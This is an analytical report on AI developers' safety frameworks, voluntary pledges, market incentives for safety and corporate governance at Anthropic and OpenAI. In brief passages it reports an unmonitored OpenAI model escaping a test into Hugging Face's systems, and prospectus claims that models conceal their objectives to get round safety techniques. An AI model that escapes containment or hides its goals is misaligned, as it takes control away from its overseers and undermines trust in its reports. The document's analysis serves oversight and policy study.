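OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI can't drop to the rival's level. But staying above that level is a low standard, because the rival may be the most careless company in the industry.

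The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, so outsiders have no right to check anything.

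In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. She also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general problem with safeguards triggered by capability, because a developer that underestimates a model won't apply the safeguards the model needs. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models, and the monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

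As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement for the framework. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a new practice of reviewing a model's safety before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI also says it is holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets the company's safety standards. The reviews sound stricter than the 2025 text, but all the post says about who decides is that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. The new framework may be firmer than this blog post, but readers should check whether it still uses the word "may".

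### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The latest version in METR's comparison is 3.0, from September 2025. The levels mark where a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the company does nothing to reduce that risk. They cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that resist human control. A model reaches the weapons level if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company has to estimate that harm itself, using scenarios it has chosen.

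Once a model reaches a capability level, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body accepts the case. The framework doesn't specify which body, so outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible for a particular launch. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and can change it in between. It aims to tell the relevant governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it hasn't dealt with.

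Google DeepMind's framework also had a clause about rivals before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The clause says that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that whether Google DeepMind follows its framework may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic gives much the same reasoning, but it moved the point to the front of its policy and attracted most of the criticism. METR's comparison counted eight developers that had set conditions for halting development, including Anthropic on the basis of its 2025 policy. All three leading developers now reserve some freedom to relax their commitments if rivals are careless, but only OpenAI promises to remain safer than those rivals.

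### Joint pledges

A company that knows its rivals will stop has less reason to carry on, so a joint pledge should in principle solve this problem. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

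The Seoul pledge is a stronger promise to stop than Anthropic now makes alone, and it has no exception for when rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, and may base them on the circumstances in which it deploys a model and "other relevant risk factors", which could include what competitors have already released. The companies also said that their approaches might evolve, as long as they explained why in public. Anthropic did explain its rewrite in public, so it can argue that it has kept the pledge. A critic can reply that a promise not to deploy dangerous models means little if a company can escape it by publishing an explanation. No one has the job of deciding between them. Four more companies signed later, making twenty, but METR found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The pledge contains no penalty for companies that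 haven't published one.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has a different design. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting President Trump, three years after several AI companies made earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. Its four points concern internal controls on what models can do, staff with enough authority to enforce those controls, third-party assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. As Duball describes them, none of these points obliges a company to hold back a model.

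The accord has had deadlines since 3 December, though no dangerous capability triggers it. CNA (2026), quoting the White House, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hired an outside auditor to do the same, and announced how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Most people can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, so on this point the accord is easier to check than any of the three company frameworks. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. The company hires the auditor, and a firm that audits model safety for six customers may be reluctant to annoy one of them.

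The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. After the December meeting, LaCasse wrote in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the deadlines were binding, but that it was unknown what would happen to a company that missed them. Missing a deadline would still embarrass a company publicly, which may matter to one with shareholders.

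LaCasse's main subject is the Dumfries House Principles, which companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed in early December. The ten principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them. They cover subjects such as prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. Signatories say they will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. These are good aims, but LaCasse describes no test, deadline or duty to stop, and says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It would therefore be hard to prove that a company had broken them. The principles are closer to the guidance in ISO 26000 than to a frontier safety framework.

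A company faces few consequences for breaking its own safety framework unless a law, such as California's, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and tells its board about any confirmed breach with a material effect on safety, but it decides for itself whether to tell the public. It handles these legal requirements in separate documents, so a reader also needs to know which document the law covers.

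| Text | What triggers it | What the company must do | Who decides | Who can change it, and how fast | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Anthropic judges that a model has passed a capability threshold | Follow its own safety plans; delay only if it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are demonstrably safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case relies on rivals' risks | The board, after consulting the Trust; publication on the day is enough | Reviewers Anthropic selects, with the Trust's approval, for some reports; a yearly check on procedure |
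| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version, which OpenAI is rewriting | OpenAI judges that a model has reached High or Critical | Hold back a High model until safeguards suffice; protect a Critical one during development; may relax if a rival is careless | Chief executive, on staff advice; the board can reverse | Chief executive, on staff advice; no notice period | Evaluators, when OpenAI thinks they are needed |
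| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind judges that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level | Complete a safety case before general release; may depend on what other developers do | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind, at any time; reviewed yearly | Nobody by right; the company aims to inform governments of serious risks |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk passes a threshold the company has set | Not develop or deploy the model if it can't reduce the risk | Each company | Each company may change its approach if it explains why | Nobody by right; companies explain what part outsiders play |
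| White House Accord, 2026 | Dates: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Form a team, hire an auditor, set internal controls, and aim to hold a board review | Each company and its board committee | Unclear | An auditor the company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Nothing specific | Follow ten general principles | Each company | Unclear | Nobody named |

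## When keeping a safety promise pays the company

A company that breaks its own safety framework usually faces no penalty, so it is more likely to keep its promise if doing so is profitable. Customers, staff, investors, insurers, governments and rivals can all make safety profitable, but only under certain conditions. A profitable promise doesn't constrain the company, which would have made the same decision for the money. It still protects the public, but only while it remains profitable.

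### Business customers

A business will pay extra for a safe model if an unsafe one would hurt the business itself. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to reveal customers' balances to other people, and it can run thousands of test conversations before it signs a contract. It also needs an alternative supplier, since a developer without competitors has little reason to care what the bank's tests find. These conditions mostly hold for everyday failures like leaked balances.

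The chemical industry provides good evidence that buyers can influence their suppliers. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on safety and the environment. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) tracked the programme's spread across 195 countries from 1985 to 2017. A national chemical association was much more likely to join if its country exported chemicals to countries that had already joined, whereas the country's total volume of chemical trade made no difference. This is probably because campaigners expect importers in the programme to demand similar standards of their foreign suppliers. However, the study measures membership, and a supplier can join without making its plant any safer.

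Customers can also penalize a company for keeping a safety promise. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). In October Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, in which it warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

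Even a cautious customer mainly looks for dangers to itself. A bank, for example, gains nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus, and it will be annoyed if the filter blocks its own harmless questions.

### Staff

Good AI researchers are scarce and can quickly find another job, so their employer has to care what they think of it. If they value safety, a company known for it can also hire more cheaply. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports field experiments in two online labour markets, where workers asked for less pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment by Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List, who set up a real data business and varied what they told people who enquired about jobs. Saying that the work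 would help underprivileged children raised interest by 26%, nearly as much as the 33% increase from offering $15 an hour instead of $11.

These job seekers knew only what the employer had told them, so a company might get the same benefit from a reputation it doesn't deserve. Its employees will eventually see how it behaves, and some will object. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic filed for its stock market listing anyway. A resignation hurts a company most when the person is hard to replace and others follow. If worried employees leave and less worried ones replace them, the pressure from staff falls. Many employees also own shares, so a delayed launch may cost them money.

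Working for a good cause may even make some people behave worse. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the feeling that a good deed entitles you to a bad one. List and Momeni tested it in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* by hiring more than 1,500 people online to transcribe images, with part of the wage paid in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the advance and doing nothing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some read that their employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Introducing CSR raised the number of workers who cheated by 24%.

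Chicago Booth, apparently describing an earlier draft with more than 3,000 workers, reports that cheating rose by 20%, or by 30% when the message presented the charitable gift as made on the workers' behalf. In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and gave the money to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they diverted 5% of the wage and by 53% when they diverted 29%, though resentment at lower pay may explain some of the increase.

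*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite. The researchers hired people online to phone a list of numbers and report the results. They secretly owned the numbers, so they knew who was lying. Workers who had read about their employer's social responsibility misreported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five, about the same reduction as signing an honour code achieved. But they claimed undeserved bonuses just as often as the other workers. Burbano and Chiles also point out that List and Momeni's main results were statistically significant only when the message said the donation was on the workers' behalf, which most companies don't say.

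AI companies come closer to that wording than most companies, because they tell staff that their own work helps to make a dangerous technology safe. An engineer who believes this might feel entitled to skip a tedious check. But engineers neglecting a danger to the public are very different from strangers cheating an employer out of small sums, and nobody seems to have run the experiment inside an AI company. On this evidence, an AI company would be unwise to rely on its mission to keep its staff careful.

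### Investors and insurers

Investors have a reason to want safety if accidents lower the share price. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this for 92 accidents that injured or killed someone in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. Over the five days after an accident, the firm responsible lost about 1% of its expected share value on average. A death cost it a further 2.6%. Large firms lost much less than small ones.

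Anthropic's value could exceed $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so a 1% loss would be $10 billion. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a safety failure to reach investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and the loss of business customers' trust. But investors also punish slow growth. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, less than people had hoped, and that the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Prediction markets are a much cruder measure than share prices, but if the figure is roughly right, Anthropic lost a larger share of its value from a disappointing quarter than the average chemical firm lost from an accident.

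Investors who want more safety need some influence over decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders on those matters, whether to demand more safety or to force a reckless launch.

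An insurer that charges careful companies less rewards caution every year, even if no accident happens. To do this, it needs a way to tell which companies are careful and enough money to pay claims. After Bhopal, an insurance broker said that underwriters were treating all chemical operations alike, including those that posed no danger to the public, so firms gained little by being careful. Anthropic's prospectus warns that for a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. Insurers are more likely to reward precautions against common, limited harms such as data leaks, because they can learn from past claims.

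### Governments and rivals

Some companies behave well in the hope of avoiding regulation. That works if the threat is credible and good behaviour makes regulation less likely. Holtmaat and colleagues write that the chemical industry set up Responsible Care to win back its legitimacy and possibly to pre-empt regulation. Congress legislated anyway, requiring plants to tell their neighbours about hazards and report their toxic releases. The threat also fades as people forget the disaster that prompted it. It is hard to say how strong the threat is in AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes politicians in both American parties campaigning against AI, but the White House has so far settled for an accord without penalties. Lobbying against a law may also cost a company less than the precautions that would make the law unnecessary.

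Companies also have reason to worry about the behaviour of others in their industry, because they share what Barnett and King call a "reputation commons", a good name that any one firm can damage. To measure the damage, Barnett and King looked at the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after each accident at another firm, leaving out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of the American version of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, roughly what the firm at fault lost on average over the whole period. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

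The timing alone doesn't prove that the programme reduced the losses, because investors might have forgotten Bhopal. Barnett and King checked whether the time since Bhopal explained the pattern and found that it added little to the explanation. They take no position on whether losses of this size led firms to create the programme, but think fear of larger accidents was part of the reason.

Political scientists call a voluntary programme like this a club. Members spend money on precautions and expect a benefit that non-members can't get, such as more customers or an easier time with regulators. Without that benefit, each firm would rather stay out and let the others improve the industry's reputation. Barnett and King also explain when outsiders can take membership as a sign that a firm is careful. Membership has to be too expensive for careless firms but worth the price for careful ones. Somebody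 credible, usually an outside auditor, has to check that members follow the rules, and customers or others must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

When Barnett and King studied Responsible Care, it had no outside certification, and members' shares fell as much as non-members' did when another firm had an accident. But other firms' shares fell less if the accident was at a member firm. Barnett and King think this was because members told the public more about their risks. Cleaner plants probably weren't the reason, since members didn't cut pollution any faster than other firms. Non-members therefore benefited without joining. The American trade association dealt with this by requiring Responsible Care of all its members, who had other reasons to belong.

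The White House Accord partly meets these conditions, because each signatory promises to hire an outside auditor. But a careless developer gives up very little by signing, so customers can't conclude much from a signature. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. If the public blames all AI companies for one company's accident, as investors did with chemical firms, Anthropic will suffer for mistakes it didn't make.

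### Why rare disasters are different

Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of a disaster each year and a careless rival runs a 2% risk. The careful developer has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careless one has an 82% chance. Both will probably have clean records, so customers, investors and insurers who judge by results will treat them alike, even though the careful developer will have spent more money.

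Outsiders could inspect the precautions instead of waiting for results, but AI precautions are hard to judge even for the company taking them. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure how well they are aligned. A company that isn't sure how safe its model is can't convincingly prove its safety to an insurer or a customer.

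The costs of a disaster also fall mostly on other people. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose only $50 billion, a twentieth of the cost. Managers who cared only about profit would therefore spend far too little on prevention, even if they estimated the risk perfectly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He suggests that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs to everyone else.

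Small accidents may partly make up for this. Barnett and King cite research suggesting that a minor incident in an unfamiliar technology can alarm the public more than a deadly train crash, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. If an AI company loses a great deal of business over a leak or a hacking incident that hurts nobody, it has a commercial reason to fix faults that might later cause a disaster. But it would also have a strong motive to keep small incidents quiet.

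### The release game

Competition weakens these incentives further. Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model that needs three more months of safety work. Each must decide whether to delay the launch or release now, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are the value to each company, including any damage to its reputation but excluding harm to the public.

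| | Birch delays | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder delays | Alder 8, Birch 8 | Alder 2, Birch 10 |
| Alder releases | Alder 10, Birch 2 | Alder 5, Birch 5 |

If Birch delays, Alder gets 10 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If Birch releases, Alder gets 5 by releasing and 2 by delaying. Alder does better by releasing in either case, and Birch is in the same position, so both release and get 5, even though each would get 8 if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to delay doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

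Delaying together pays more than releasing together only if a rushed launch hurts the companies, for example through the shared damage to reputation that Barnett and King measured. If investors and customers forgave every accident, delaying together might pay less than 5, and neither company would want to wait even if it could trust the other.

The companies' incentives change if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each company delays for as long as the other does, but if either releases early, both release in every later round. By breaking the agreement, Alder gains 2 once, because it gets 10 instead of 8. In every later round it loses 3, because it gets 5 instead of 8. Whether this is worth it depends on how much Alder cares about the future. Let d be the value it puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The later rounds are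 together worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d / (1 − d). Alder will keep delaying if

3 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 2, which means d ≥ 0.4.

When d is 0.4, all the later rounds together are worth two-thirds of a round today, so Alder's future losses are worth 2, the same as its gain from cheating. Most companies value next year's profits at far more than 0.4 of this year's, so the condition looks easy to meet.

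However, d also depends on whether there will be a next round. If Alder values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's but sees a 60% chance that this launch will decide the race, its d is only 0.36, and it will release. Some developers may see the race this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If both companies know which round is the last, they will both release in it. They then have no reason to delay in the round before, and so on back to the first.

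Alder also has to be able to see a breach. If Birch can cheat for two rounds before Alder notices, Birch gains 2 twice and its losses start later, so the minimum value of d rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. A skipped safety test is much harder to notice than an early launch, so companies may manage to agree on release dates and still cheat on the tests. They can also see a breach that never happened, after which neither ever delays again. If they return to delaying after one round of retaliation, they can recover from such a mistake, but the penalty for cheating is smaller and d must be at least two-thirds.

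If d is high enough and every breach is visible, delay can last once it has started, but the companies may never start it. If Alder expects Birch to release every time, Alder's best response is to do the same, however much it values the future.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the release game, a company that promises to delay whatever happens gets 2 while its rival gets 10, so the rival has no reason to stop. A company that promises to delay for as long as its rival does gives the rival a reason to delay. Critics dislike promises that depend on what rivals do, and with some reason, but the details of the condition matter more than whether there is one.

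The promise has to be to delay release by default, and to release only after a rival commits a breach that others can confirm. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals is fairly close to this, since two evenly matched companies that adopted it would both keep their safeguards until one of them broke the rules. Anthropic's current policy works the other way round, so two such companies with its clause could both go ahead while each waited for proof that the other was safe. Google DeepMind's clause is too vague for a rival to tell which action would end Google DeepMind's restraint.

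The threat in the game is also odd, because Alder punishes Birch by releasing a model that may hurt the public. OpenAI limits this risk by promising to remain more protective than the careless rival, but that makes the punishment milder and so a weaker deterrent. It would be better to punish a breach without endangering anyone, for example by having large customers agree to stop buying from a company that skipped its tests.

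Companies can't easily make a binding contract with each other to delay releases. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often prevents industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members, and a joint decision to hold back products can look like a cartel. Companies can more easily make breaches visible. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do. If its rivals did the same, and the evaluators could publish what they found, each company would know much sooner whether the others were keeping their promises. A developer that let nobody in could still release early, and the others would then have to decide whether to keep waiting.

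## Who can enforce the promise from inside the company

A developer racing its rivals gains by releasing early, so someone inside the company must be able to enforce its safety promise when the chief executive wants to launch. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the directors' duties depend on the company's legal form.

### Directors of an ordinary company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Its law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders (the duty of loyalty). In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising website, had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. He ruled that directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy that openly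 rejects making money for the stockholders.

An AI company's board could get into trouble by announcing that it was giving up profits for humanity's sake. But directors rarely need to say so, because the business judgment rule gives them wide discretion. Courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, and won't second-guess a decision unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. In a well-known Illinois case, a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued over lost ticket sales because the club's president refused to install floodlights for night games. The president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood, and in 1968 the court declined to interfere. The rule similarly protects a board that delays a model for six months for the sake of the company's reputation.

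The rule makes safety promises harder to judge. Lawyers will advise directors to give a business reason for every costly precaution, so even a sincere sacrifice will look like self-interest in the minutes. If the board agrees to sell the company for cash, directors also have less room for caution, because they must seek the best price even if a lower bidder would be more careful with the technology.

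The business judgment rule protects a board's decision to launch a product as much as a decision to wait. The main exception is for boards that don't monitor serious risks at all. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Four years later, the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors because the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Directors of an AI company who never hear about dangerous capabilities could face a similar suit. But if they hear about a danger and lawfully launch anyway, the stockholders will probably lose.

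Directors can't restrain a launch they don't know about, so a board that learns of safety decisions from outside the company isn't doing its job. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### What a benefit corporation changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of those affected, so Craigslist's directors could have defended their policy more openly under this law. But the statute doesn't assign weights to these three considerations. A court will accept any balance that well-informed directors without a conflict of interest choose, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The law is close to Freeman's stakeholder approach and has the same weakness, since directors can defend either delaying a model or launching it.

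Only stockholders can sue over the board's failure to balance interests. If a chatbot harms a teenager, the directors should have considered her interests, but the statute says they owe her no duty. She can sue over her injury but not over that failure. In a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

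Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore let many more people sue. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Now about 24,000 shares are enough, which cost about $2 million at the offer price of $83. Many pension funds and some rich individuals could afford that.

Even so, a suit is unlikely. Delaware's courts have published hardly any rulings on the balancing duty, partly because most benefit corporations are private companies whose investors knew about the public purpose when they bought in. The standard also favours directors. A plaintiff who wins will probably get a court order rather than money, because most charters exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the statute doesn't treat poor balancing as disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise. Stockholders who do sue may want less caution, since an investor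 who thinks the company is too cautious can also complain that the board has struck the wrong balance, and has more money at stake.

A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Directors who balance that benefit against stockholders' interests will sometimes decide against the stockholders. If several reports in a row include no decision that cost the company money, the duty to balance these interests probably isn't affecting the directors' decisions.

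### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and set the price on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. The company's charter names its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors can cite "development" to argue for a launch because humanity needs the benefits, or "responsible" to argue for waiting because launching would be irresponsible.

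The company responds to this vagueness by controlling who the directors are. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
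| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

According to Anthropic, the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent than almost anyone else involved. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also can't dismiss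 the chief executive directly. They would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do it. That could take weeks, while a company can launch a model in a day, so the trust is better able to punish a bad decision than to prevent one.

The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the *authorised* seats, but the trust may not have filled them all. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was vacant by early October. That left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive had the casting vote. A trust seat that stays empty for months is an easily checked sign that the trust isn't working.

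Another sign would be a board that lacks people who can judge safety evidence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The criticism is fair, though a drug company's chief executive knows about stopping a product after a bad trial. The committee mainly needs its own expert advisers, so that it doesn't depend on the staff whose work it checks. KSL also reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

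The founders' share decides shareholder proposals and a minority of the board seats. Any four of the seven founders can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says that the share's weight adjusts if the company issues more stock, so new stock doesn't dilute it. If the founders can't reach a majority, the vote generally follows the split among Class A holders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes the share back without payment 450 days later. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer.

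This protects the founders from impatient investors, but they are investors themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, according to the amended prospectus, each founder has at least 241 million Class A shares, some as options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive to launch early but doesn't remove it. If the founders wanted to launch and the trust wanted to wait, it would matter a great deal who could change the trust's powers.

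*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, describes a failsafe that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's but notes that investors can use this failsafe to end the trust. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. This reduces the threat from outside investors but leaves the trust weakest against the people it supervises. The public can't check the details because, according to loops, the trust agreement was still confidential in October. The clearest sign of failure would be an amendment to the trust soon after the trustees had resisted management.

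Anthropic also warns investors that it could delay or abandon opportunities to serve its purpose, even where this hurts near-term shareholder value. The warning makes a delay easier, because stockholders who lose money will struggle to claim that the company misled them. But Anthropic does not commit to slowing down, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, new shareholders may be unpleasantly surprised.

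### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In an October 2025 reorganisation, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so it has more power over the board than Anthropic's trust does.

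OpenAI couldn't safely do this without the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf and could have sued to stop it. They agreed not to object, on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
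- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

On paper, these are the strongest internal safeguards at any leading developer. The mission-only rule removes the balancing that makes a benefit corporation's duty easy to satisfy, and the committee can stop a launch directly, which Anthropic's trust can't. The attorneys general can also go to court without owning shares. Private plaintiffs have had less success. For example, after a jury trial that lasted weeks, a federal court dismissed Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, said he would appeal.

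The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company have largely the same directors. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two separate directors can object, but they can't outvote the others. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and its charitable plans depend on it, so even a director who ignored every other stockholder would have a reason to care about the share price.

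The conditions can also change. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. Such a request would be a bad sign, and so would the committee never using its powers. OpenAI paused training and held back a model in 2026, but if management made those decisions and told the committee afterwards, they are little evidence that the committee could stop a launch that management wanted.

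### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta and Google have no trust or foundation above the board. Founders control both companies through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent. The founders could pay for an expensive delay without fearing the other stockholders, but nobody inside either company could force them to.

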